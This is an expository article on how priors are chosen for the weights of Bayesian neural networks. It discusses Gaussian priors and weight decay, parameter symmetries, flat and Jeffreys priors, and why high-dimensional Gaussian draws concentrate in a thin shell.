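# Choosing Priors over Neural Network Weights

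## What a prior over network weights is

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each. The modeller chooses a distribution before training, called the prior, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. The benefit is a better account of uncertainty. Ordinary networks are often overconfident, and Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, expect Bayesian ones to grow less certain on inputs far from the training data. The drawback is that the modeller has to choose a prior.

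Choosing a prior is manageable in simple statistical models. In a regression of house price on floor area, the slope is measured in euros per square metre, and a seller who has never looked at the data could still give a plausible range for it, say 2,000 to 8,000. A normal distribution with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 1,500 would express that range quite well. No one can do the same for weight number 41,207 of an image classifier. It multiplies the output of one internal unit on its way to another, it has no unit of measurement, and nobody has grounds for thinking 0.3 more plausible than −2. Lee observes in *Priors for Neural Networks* that the parameters of a network have no interpretable meaning in most cases. Bayes' rule still requires a prior distribution over all of the network's weights, which can number in the thousands or millions.

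### From weights to functions

A network passes its input $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix, adds a vector of offsets (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h^{(0)} = x.$$

A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, the last layer instead uses the softmax, which turns the layer's numbers into one probability per class. From here on, "weights" means all the entries of the $W$ and $b$, including the biases. Together they form a vector $w$, and each setting of $w$ gives a function $f(x; w)$ from inputs to outputs.

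The number of parameters grows quickly with network size. *MPL-HMC* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits from 100 input numbers, with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. Each hidden layer has 100 × 100 weights plus 100 biases, and the output layer has 1,010 parameters, for a total of 21,210. Modern architectures have millions or billions of parameters.

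### Bayes' rule for a network

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data and $p(w)$ for the prior. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed labels if the weights are $w$. For a classifier it is the product, over the training examples, of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For regression, modellers usually assume that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

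$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over all weight settings, weighted by the prior. It does not depend on $w$, so it does not affect the shape of the posterior, but statisticians use it to compare models. It is very sensitive to the prior. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* that changing the prior can give any value between the worst and the best likelihood the model can reach.

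To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian averages over the posterior, so that every weight setting contributes in proportion to its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

The same average taken over the prior is the prior predictive, the model's predictions before any training:

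$$p(y^* \mid x^*) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

One can examine a prior over weights by repeatedly drawing a set of weights from it and running the network. This produces a collection of predictions, which people have opinions about even when they have none about weights. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, regard the prior predictive distribution as the fundamental tool for understanding a prior before data arrive.

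There is also a shortcut that drops the averaging and keeps only the weight setting where the posterior is highest, the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution. Taking logarithms and discarding $p(\mathcal{D})$ gives

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)\big].$$

Arbel and colleagues do not count a single point estimate of the weights as properly Bayesian, because it does not show how many other weight settings would have fit the data about as well.

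### The isotropic Gaussian prior and weight decay

The usual choice for $p(w)$ is the isotropic Gaussian prior, $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$. Every weight is independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 1$, the modeller is asserting that each weight lies between −2 and 2 with about 95% probability, that positive and negative values are equally likely, and that learning one weight would give no information about any other. Only one number is left to choose. (Some modellers pick a separate $\sigma$ for each layer.)

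Two lines connect this prior to ordinary training. Up to a constant, the log of the prior is a squared length, and putting it into the MAP formula and flipping the sign gives a penalised loss:

$$\log p(w) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{const},$$

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \Big[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w \rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the standard training loss, which is cross-entropy for a classifier and squared error, up to scale, for regression with Gaussian noise. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights used to reduce overfitting, with coefficient $1/(2\sigma^2)$. So training a network with weight decay searches for the MAP solution under a Gaussian prior.

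A narrower prior gives stronger weight decay. A $\sigma$ of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.5, and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 gives 2. These coefficients are much larger than those in typical training code because the formula assumes a loss summed over the training examples, while most code averages it. With 50,000 examples, averaging turns the coefficient of 2 into 0.00004. Other priors also correspond to penalties. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, leads to a penalty on the weights' absolute values, and a flat prior leads to no penalty.

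### Approximating the posterior

For a neural network, the integrals above have no closed form, so practitioners approximate them. The approximation methods differ in how faithfully their results reflect the prior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle, using gradients of the log posterior as the force. Given enough steps, the samples follow the true posterior, so many researchers treat this kind of sampling as the gold standard, but every step requires a pass through all the training data. Stochastic-gradient sampling takes less compute because it estimates the gradient from a small batch. It also adds random noise, so that something close to an ordinary training run keeps moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point.

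Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The "mean-field" version treats all the weights as independent. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP solution and sets its width from the local curvature of the posterior. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, without approximating the posterior. If the training used weight decay, each network is roughly a MAP solution.

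### How the Gaussian became standard

The framework dates from the early 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay used the marginal likelihood to choose the amount and type of weight decay, and to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Choosing the amount of decay sets $\sigma$, the prior's width, so the width came from the training data. Lee describes this as a data-dependent prior that avoids having to put much information into parameters nobody can interpret.

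The sampling approach came from Radford Neal in Toronto. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, argued that searching for one "optimal" weight vector leads to overfitting, and proposed averaging the outputs of many networks sampled from the posterior. Neal's 1994 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which became a standard book in 1996, noted that the prior over parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Neal therefore looked for priors that behave sensibly as the network grows without limit. Some of these become Gaussian processes, which are well-understood distributions over functions. With such priors and an early form of HMC, large networks gave good results on small data sets, and Neal concluded that a Bayesian need not use a smaller network because the data set is small.

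Nothing in this history shows that the isotropic Gaussian is the correct prior. Arbel and colleagues find no theoretical evidence that it is preferable to other priors, and attribute its wide use to its well-studied mathematics. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives much the same reasons, including the simple formula for its logarithm. The Gaussian is also easy to sample, works conveniently with Gaussian approximations in variational inference, and matches the weight decay that people were already using.

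The Gaussian prior remains the default. *MPL-HMC* puts a unit-variance Gaussian on every weight of its 21,210-weight digit classifier and describes this as a standard, weakly informative choice. *probly* (2026), a software package for measuring uncertainty, uses a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 in its benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the much larger ImageNet, the benchmark centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If that network was trained on the same ImageNet labels, the data are counted twice and the distribution is not a true prior.

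### Three jobs for a prior

Whether the default prior is good depends on what the modeller wants it for. Gelman and colleagues observe that a prior can encode information about the problem, stabilise inference when there are many parameters, or simply make it possible to apply Bayes' rule. For neural networks, it helps to call these purposes stating a belief, regularising, and providing a default.

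*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) describes the orthodox Bayesian view that a prior should accurately reflect what one thinks about the parameters before seeing data. Gelman and colleagues show how much this can matter using a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more girls. But the proportion of girls at birth barely varies between populations, so Gelman and colleagues tried a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The estimated difference fell from 8 points to 0.007. They could choose that prior because a difference in birth rates has units and a long demographic record, both of which an individual network weight lacks.

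A modeller uses a default prior when they have no belief to state. The prior has to give a valid posterior and work acceptably on a wide range of problems. A flat prior on all parameters fails the first requirement for networks. The likelihood can approach a positive constant as some weights go to infinity, and Lee shows that the posterior then has an infinite integral, so it is not a probability distribution. A Gaussian prior avoids this because its density falls off fast enough.

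A prior used as a regulariser is meant to keep the network from overfitting, and it is judged by the network's error on new data. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) introduces the Gaussian prior in these terms. Lee shows the effect by comparing five priors on one small problem, predicting ground-level ozone from the day of the year. The weight-decay prior produced a very smooth curve, while the flat prior let the fit follow many more of the ups and downs. By changing the variance, Lee could have moved the weight-decay curve anywhere from a horizontal line at the average ozone level to the flat-prior fit. Adjusting the variance until the predictions improve is good practice for a regulariser, though it would be odd if the prior were meant to express a belief.

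Much of the disagreement over the Gaussian prior arises because people judge it for different purposes. Fortuin finds the habit of defaulting to it "troubling", and *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for the Laplace approximation, calls a good prior on weights "virtually impossible" to formulate because no one can interpret the weights. These are complaints about the Gaussian as a belief. Chang's defence, that there is no strong evidence of Gaussian priors being particularly bad, rests on preliminary experiments with small networks and simple problems, and barely addresses whether the priors express anyone's beliefs. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, go further and advocate the isotropic Gaussian, noting among other things that it preserves several of the symmetries a network can have. The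 review *Machine Learning* (2025) accepts both that the prior on the parameters is difficult to justify and that the resulting model may still perform well.

Llorente and colleagues warn that a diffuse prior that counts as uninformative for estimating parameters can be highly informative for choosing between models. Suppose a modeller gives a parameter a uniform prior over a wide interval by default, and the likelihood is negligible near the ends. Doubling the interval leaves the posterior almost unchanged, but it halves the prior density everywhere inside the original interval and so halves the marginal likelihood. If someone sets $\sigma$ by convention and then ranks network architectures by marginal likelihood, the ranking will depend partly on that convention.

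## Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

The complaint that weights cannot carry beliefs goes back at least to Neal's thesis, and people still make it. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, write that the prior "is rarely meaningful" for Bayesian neural networks. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) blames heavy overparametrisation: when a network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, it is hard to see how the distribution of the weights relates to the data. The underlying argument has four steps:

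1. A prior states a belief, and a belief has to be about something.
2. The effect of one weight on the output depends on the values of the other weights.
3. Many different weight settings give exactly the same function.
4. So a belief about the task, such as how steeply ozone rises in spring, does not fix a distribution for any one weight.

A prior needs to be about something only if the modeller means it as a belief, rather than just as a regulariser. That something need not be physical. Someone who has trained many image classifiers may expect the weights to come out small, which is a belief about what training produces. But it is not obvious that someone who knows the task well and has never trained a network can say anything about an individual weight.

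### The effect of a weight depends on the other weights

Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\,\phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an outgoing weight $v_j$. A small change in $w_{jk}$, the weight from input $k$ to unit $j$, changes the output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{jk}} = v_j\,\phi'(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\,x_k.$$

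If $v_j$ is zero, the weight does nothing, and if $v_j$ changes sign, so does the weight's effect. The factor $\phi'$ depends on all of the unit's other incoming weights. In a deeper network, a sum over every path from the unit to the output takes the place of $v_j$.

This dependence is harmless when there is only one hidden unit. Lee's *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* plots the function $1 + 2/(1+e^{6-10x})$, a single unit with a logistic activation (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1). The function rises from about 1 to about 3 and is halfway up at $x = 0.6$. A modeller with a view about where the rise happens could turn it into a prior, but that prior would have to cover the bias and the incoming weight jointly, because the halfway point is the ratio of the bias to the weight.

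Lee then fits two such units to measurements of the acceleration of a motorcyclist's head in the milliseconds after a crash. The fit is good, but the units have nearly the same midpoint and steepness, and their outputs are about a hundred times larger than the accelerations in the data. The fitted curve is the small difference between these two huge S-curves. It also has more bends than there are units, so we can't match each bend to its own unit. A modeller who used the data to set the scale of the prior on the outgoing weights would have almost ruled out this curve.

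When the rises of hidden units lie far apart, we can still interpret each unit and its weights separately. But Lee thinks that hidden units usually overlap in real problems, and that adding units and inputs makes the weights harder to interpret.

### Different weights, same function

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. The simplest is permutation, since swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Another symmetry depends on the activation function. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels this.

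A layer of 100 tanh units has $100! \approx 9.3 \times 10^{157}$ orderings and $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations of signs. Apart from coincidences such as two identical units, every weight setting therefore belongs to a group of

$$100! \times 2^{100} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{188}$$

settings that compute the same function. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, give the corresponding figure for 128 units, $1.31 \times 10^{254}$, and show that the counts for successive hidden layers multiply. A second layer of 100 tanh units would raise the count to about $10^{376}$.

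These symmetries limit what data can reveal about a single weight. If the prior treats all hidden units alike and is symmetric about zero, as the isotropic Gaussian does, then the posterior has the same symmetries, whatever the data. The weight from input 3 to unit 17 therefore has the same posterior distribution as the weight from input 3 to unit 18. For every setting in which that weight is positive, there is an equally probable setting in which it is negative and the function is the same, so its posterior mean is zero and even unlimited data would not reveal its sign.

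ReLU networks have a continuous symmetry. Because $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any $\alpha > 0$, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden unit has its own free factor $\alpha$, so infinitely many weight settings compute the same function.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists further examples. If a classifier ends in a softmax, adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, each attention head compares "queries" with "keys" through the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix can be undone by a matching change to the second. If the queries and keys have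 64 entries each, this gives a single head $64^2 = 4{,}096$ directions in which its weights can change without affecting its output.

A sceptic could object that the redundancy is only a matter of labelling, and a theorem supports this for tanh networks. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel proved that two tanh networks with the same output for all inputs differ only by permutations and sign flips. The theorem holds under mild conditions: all weights and biases are non-zero, the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. If a modeller then fixed a convention, for example that every bias is positive and each layer lists its units by increasing bias, every weight would be a definite property of the function.

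Fefferman and Markel's proof extends the network's output to complex-valued inputs and finds the weights from the places where the extended function becomes infinite, which are not something anyone has opinions about. The theorem also requires perfect knowledge of the function. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that two networks can compute almost identical functions even though no weights for one lie near any weights for the other. The proof assumes only that the activation function has bounded slope and is not constant. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) examines the same problem for ReLU networks. Lee mentions a small practical case in which Robinson fitted two networks of three hidden units each and got very similar curves from completely different weights. Finite, noisy data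 cannot distinguish such functions, so a convention for labelling the hidden units does not give a single weight a meaning.

Two weight settings of a ReLU network can also compute the same function when permutation and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. For example, a single unit $\text{ReLU}(ax+b)$ outputs zero for every input if $(a,b)$ is $(0,0)$ or $(0,-1)$, and no rescaling turns one pair into the other. According to Zhao and colleagues, two-layer ReLU networks have no such hidden symmetries except in a degenerate case, but deeper networks are more complicated.

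### Two weights and one slope

The smallest example needs only two weights:

$$f(x) = w_1 w_2 x.$$

The function $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ is a straight line through the origin with slope $\beta = w_1 w_2$. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give $f(x) = x$, so no data could distinguish them. Under a Gaussian prior with unit variance, the log density of a pair is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this is $-1$ for the first pair and $-50.005$ for the second, so the prior density is about $2 \times 10^{21}$ times higher at $(1, 1)$ even though both pairs give the same function.

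The prior is still consistent, because its density describes only one way of writing the line $f(x) = x$. To find how plausible the line itself is, we add up the prior over the whole curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. Averaging over the posterior does this automatically, but a method that works from a single point does not. For a given slope, the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is at least $|w_1 w_2| = |\beta|$, with equality only when $|w_1| = |w_2| = \sqrt{|\beta|}$. The MAP solution therefore gives the two weights equal magnitude, a property Kobialka and colleagues call balancedness. The penalty is then proportional to $|\beta|$, so at the MAP solution a Gaussian prior on the two weights acts like a Laplace prior on the slope.

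Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show how the choice of pair can affect an uncertainty estimate. They study $f(x) = c\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$ with $a$, $c$ and all inputs positive, which is the same line. They use the Laplace approximation and choose the prior's precision $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$ by maximising the approximate marginal likelihood. The result is

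$$\lambda^\star = \frac{-\kappa q + \sqrt{\kappa^2 q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2}, \qquad q = a^2 + c^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. The function depends on the product $ac$, but $\lambda^\star$ depends on $a^2 + c^2$. With very little data, say $\kappa = 1$, the pair $(1,1)$ gives $\lambda^\star \approx 0.41$ and the pair $(10, 0.1)$ gives $0.01$. The variance of the predicted slope comes out at 0.83 in the first case and 1.00 in the second.

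Pal and Rai's remedy is to rescale each hidden unit of the trained network to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing weights before applying the isotropic Gaussian, so that all equivalent networks give the same answer. In the original coordinates, this amounts to a prior whose variances depend on the trained weights, so the modeller could not have written it down before seeing the data. The inconsistency should be small for a network trained all the way to the MAP solution, because such a network is already balanced.

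A prior that respected the rescaling symmetry would have to treat $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(\alpha w_1, w_2/\alpha)$ alike for every $\alpha > 0$. Kobialka and colleagues give the example $p(w_1, w_2) \propto 1/(w_1 w_2)$, with absolute values for negative weights. Any such prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. For a fixed slope, it must give the range of $w_1$ from 1 to 10 as much probability as the range from 10 to 100, and the same again for every further factor of ten. The posterior is also improper, however much data there is, because the likelihood is constant along the curve. Any proper prior must therefore break the symmetry, and the Gaussian does so in favour of balanced weights.

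The example also gives the fourth step of the argument a precise form. Suppose a modeller believes that the slope is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. There are many ways to express this with two weights:

- Fix $w_1 = 1$ and give $w_2$ a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
- Fix $w_1 = 10$ and give $w_2$ a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.
- Toss a coin to set $w_1$ to $1$ or $-1$, draw the slope, and set $w_2 = \beta / w_1$. The distribution of $w_2$ is then symmetric about zero.

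All three lead to the same predictions under exact inference, so the belief about the line does not determine the distribution of $w_2$. It does rule out most joint distributions over the pair. Nobody can therefore write a prior by considering one weight at a time, but a distribution over all the weights together can still express a belief. Alberts and Bilionis construct such distributions from a Gaussian process's kernel, the function that specifies how strongly outputs at different inputs vary together.

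### Many hidden units

Kobialka and colleagues extend the example to $M$ hidden units, in what they call a 1-M-1 network:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x.$$

The function is still a line with one slope, $\beta = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}$, but the network now has $2M$ weights. The network has the rescaling, sign-flip and permutation symmetries, and also a rotation symmetry, because the slope is the inner product of $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ and does not change when both vectors are rotated together. The isotropic Gaussian preserves all of these symmetries except rescaling.

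At the highest prior density for a given slope, the two weights of each hidden unit have equal size, but nothing determines how much each unit contributes to the slope. The weights that reach this maximum are $\mathbf{w}_1 = \sqrt{|\beta|}\,\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 = \text{sign}(\beta)\sqrt{|\beta|}\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is any vector of length 1. If $\beta = 1$ and $M = 100$, one unit can produce the whole slope, with both of its weights equal to 1 and all others zero, or each of the 100 units can have two weights of 0.1. The sum of the squared weights is 2 in both cases, so the prior density is the same. In this example, a single weight can have any value between $-1$ and $1$ at the maximum.

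Knowing the slope $\beta$ exactly gives little information about any one unit. Kobialka and colleagues find that, given $\beta$, each weight still has mean zero, and the two weights of a unit have covariance $\beta/M$, where $M$ is the number of units. With $\beta = 1$, a prior variance of 1 and 100 units, their correlation is about 0.01, and each weight's distribution stays close to the prior.

Balancedness also holds on average in deeper networks. For ReLU networks without biases, Kobialka and colleagues prove that, for any two adjacent layers with the same prior variance $\tau^2$,

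$$\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert W_{l+1}\rVert^2 = \tau^2 (d_l - d_{l+1}),$$

where the averages are over the posterior and $d_l$ is the number of weights in layer $l$. Under the prior alone, the expected squared size of a layer is $\tau^2 d_l$, so the theorem implies that the data shift this quantity by the same amount in every layer. Biases disturb the pattern, mostly in the first and last layers.

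### Having no opinion is not neutral

If nobody can interpret the weights, it seems honest to admit it and use a prior that favors no particular values. Lee made this case in 2003, arguing that it may be unwise to pretend to understand the parameters by giving them a proper prior, and proposed a flat prior on all the weights.

A prior can be flat in one parameterization of a network and far from flat in another. Take a logistic unit whose steepness $\gamma$ lies between 1 and 100. The width of its rise is proportional to $s = 1/\gamma$, which lies between 0.01 and 1. The probability that $\gamma$ exceeds 10 is 91% under a flat prior on $\gamma$ but 9% under a flat prior on $s$. Both priors seem to express ignorance, but they give very different probabilities that the function contains a sharp step.

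A flat prior also makes the posterior improper, partly because the likelihood does not vanish for very large weights. Two hidden units may also duplicate each other, and their outgoing weights can then grow without limit in opposite directions. Lee deals with both problems by truncating the prior. Every weight must stay below a large bound such as 100,000, and the determinant of $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ is the matrix of hidden-unit outputs on the training data, must exceed a small number such as 0.0001.

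With that bound, and ignoring the determinant condition, 99% of the prior probability for a first-layer weight lies above 1,000 in absolute value. On an input scaled to run from 0 to 1, a logistic unit with a weight that large goes from 10% to 90% of its height within less than half a percent of the range. So this prior, though intended to be uninformative, puts almost all its probability on near-vertical steps.

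Lee's test results were nonetheless good. On a simulated robot arm, the squared error was 0.00501, against 0.00549 for Neal's method and a theoretical minimum of 0.005. On California house prices, it was about 40% lower than for a network using Neal's software. On loan applications, the flat prior did slightly worse, misclassifying 31% of applications against 29%. However, all of Lee's networks were tiny, with one to six hidden units, and Lee chose their size in a separate model-selection step because a flat prior does not guard against overfitting. The results support the flat prior as a default for small networks but provide little evidence about large ones.

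Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that avoids the dependence on description. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predicted distribution of the data changes when the parameters change slightly. Under any smooth one-to-one change of parameters, the Jeffreys prior gives the same probability to the same set of models. Lee derived it for logistic networks with one hidden layer. The version Lee thinks Jeffreys would probably have recommended treats the hidden weights, output weights and noise as separate groups:

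$$p \propto \frac{1}{\tau}\,\big|F^\top F\big|^{1/2}, \qquad F_{i,(g,h)} = x_{ih}\,\Gamma_{ig}(1 - \Gamma_{ig}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision of the noise, $x_{ih}$ is input $h$ of training example $i$, and $\Gamma_{ig}$ is the output of hidden unit $g$ on that example. Each entry of $F$ measures how much a unit's output responds to one of its incoming weights. The density is low where units are saturated, because $\Gamma(1-\Gamma)$ is then close to zero, and where units duplicate each other. This shape is sensible, but Lee found that the prior is still improper and produces an improper posterior, so it also needs truncating. The Jeffreys fit followed the fluctuations in the ozone data much as the flat-prior fit did.

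For ReLU networks the Jeffreys prior fails altogether. In the two-weight example, the Fisher matrix is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is zero for every pair. The same happens wherever a continuous symmetry exists, because moving along the symmetry does not change the predictions. Even without exact symmetries, there is a milder version of the problem. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) points out that the Jeffreys prior's weighting of the parameter directions that matter depends on the volume of the directions that do not. The alternative proposed there is to choose the prior that maximises the information a finite experiment is expected to give about the parameters, which is also independent of the description. *Deep Reference Priors* (2022) pursues uninformative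 priors of this family for deep networks.

### Where weights do carry meaning

The argument is weakest for the first layer, because its weights connect to inputs with known meanings. If one input is rainfall, a modeller who thinks rainfall barely matters can expect all the weights leaving that input to be small. Permuting hidden units or flipping signs does not affect this belief, since the inputs keep their places and the weights keep their sizes. Neal built a prior on this idea, in which each weight has a Gaussian distribution whose width is the product of one number for the unit the weight leaves and another for the unit it enters. The data help to determine those numbers, and Neal reported that the method was effective at identifying the relevant inputs. However, the belief is about a whole group of weights, and does not specify how the weight from rainfall to unit 17 differs from the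 weight to unit 18.

A modeller can also design the network so that its weights are interpretable. *Hierarchical Bayesian physics-augmented neural networks for populations of hyperelastic laws* (2026) describes networks that predict how rubber-like materials stiffen as they stretch. The inputs are standardised measures of deformation, and the hidden weights are non-negative. Each weight then expresses how strongly a feature depends on a deformation measure, and each bias sets the deformation at which a unit switches from flat to rising. The Gaussian priors are wide enough for the strength of a dependence to vary over about three orders of magnitude. Non-negative weights make it much harder for units to cancel each other, as they did in Lee's motorcycle example, where the cancellation made the weights meaningless. The constraint also restricts the functions the network can represent, which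 suits this physical problem but would not suit most others.

Convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, are another exception. Arbel and colleagues explain that a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A modeller can reasonably expect adjacent entries in a filter to be similar, and researchers have since measured such correlations in trained networks. The symmetries do not affect this belief, because permuting, rescaling or flipping the sign of a whole filter leaves the correlation between its neighbouring entries unchanged. The belief is about pairs of weights, and the isotropic Gaussian excludes it by making all weights independent.

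Kobialka and colleagues argue that if the modeller cares only about the function, a prior that respects the network's symmetries is the principled starting point and does encode knowledge. Since hidden units are interchangeable, their weights should have the same distribution. Flipping signs leaves a tanh network's function unchanged, so that distribution should be symmetric about zero. The linear 1-M-1 network also has rotation symmetry, which allows a stronger conclusion. By a classical result usually credited to Maxwell, the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution with independent components that stays the same under every rotation.

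Symmetry is the best argument for the default Gaussian prior that does not rely on convenience, but it does not single out the Gaussian. Tanh and ReLU units do not have full rotation symmetry, so a Laplace distribution, or one with heavier tails, is as consistent with permutations and sign flips as a Gaussian is. In ReLU networks, no proper prior is invariant under rescaling. Symmetry also does not determine the width $\sigma$, which has a large effect on which functions the prior makes likely.

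## Covering a space of millions of weights

Even if no single weight has a meaning, a modeller might hope that a broad prior covers every network worth considering, so that the data can pick out the good ones. A prior can cover a network in two senses, and the difference between them grows with the number of weights.

### Support and mass

The support of a prior is the set of weight settings where its density is above zero. The mass of a region is the probability that a draw from the prior lands in it. A Gaussian has full support, so it excludes no network that the architecture can represent. This matters because a region with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data. But a region can have positive density throughout and still have too little mass for any realistic data set to make up for it. The posterior probability of a region $R$ is

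$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(R)\,\bar{L}(R)}{p(\mathcal{D})},$$

where $P(R)$ is its prior mass and $\bar{L}(R)$ is the average likelihood inside it. A region of excellent networks needs enough mass, as well as a high likelihood, to compete with larger regions of mediocre ones.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make the same distinction for data sets. They define a model's support as the data sets to which it gives a marginal likelihood above zero, and its inductive bias as how it distributes probability among them. A linear model supports few data sets, so with enough data it settles on a wrong answer whenever the truth is not a line. A very large fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, can represent almost anything, but in their illustration it spreads its probability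 too evenly to be much use on images. A convolutional network is also very flexible, but gives more probability to labellings that follow the structure of images. They recommend making the support as large as possible and then concentrating probability on plausible solutions.

Intuitions about one weight are a poor guide to probability mass over a whole network. ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, has about 270,000 weights. Under a unit-variance Gaussian prior, any one weight very probably lies between −2 and 2, but the probability that all 270,000 do is about $10^{-5460}$. A typical draw has about 12,300 weights outside that range.

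### The Gaussian shell

The squared distance of a draw from the origin accumulates across weights in the same way. It is the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, so it has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For $d = 270{,}000$, the mean is 270,000 and the standard deviation is 735. Taking the square root gives a distance of about $519.6 \pm 0.7$, so almost every draw from this prior lies in a thin shell around the origin. The probability of a draw closer than 510 is below $10^{-40}$.

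The density of the prior is nevertheless highest at the origin, where it is $e^{135{,}000}$ times higher than at a typical draw. Draws do not land there because there is so little room. The volume available at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$, so the distance itself has a density proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\, e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. Moving outwards, the gain in volume outweighs the fall in density until the shell, and beyond it the fall in density wins.

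This is why the MAP solution and the Bayesian model average can behave so differently. Without data, the MAP solution is the origin, where all weights are zero and the network gives the same output for every input. Practically no draw from the prior resembles that network. Data fix some combinations of weights and leave others free. In a free direction, weight decay pulls the MAP solution to zero, whereas posterior samples keep the spread of the prior. The MAP solution can therefore lie far inside the shell that contains the samples, so the Bayesian average is over networks with much longer weight vectors than the one that ordinary training finds.

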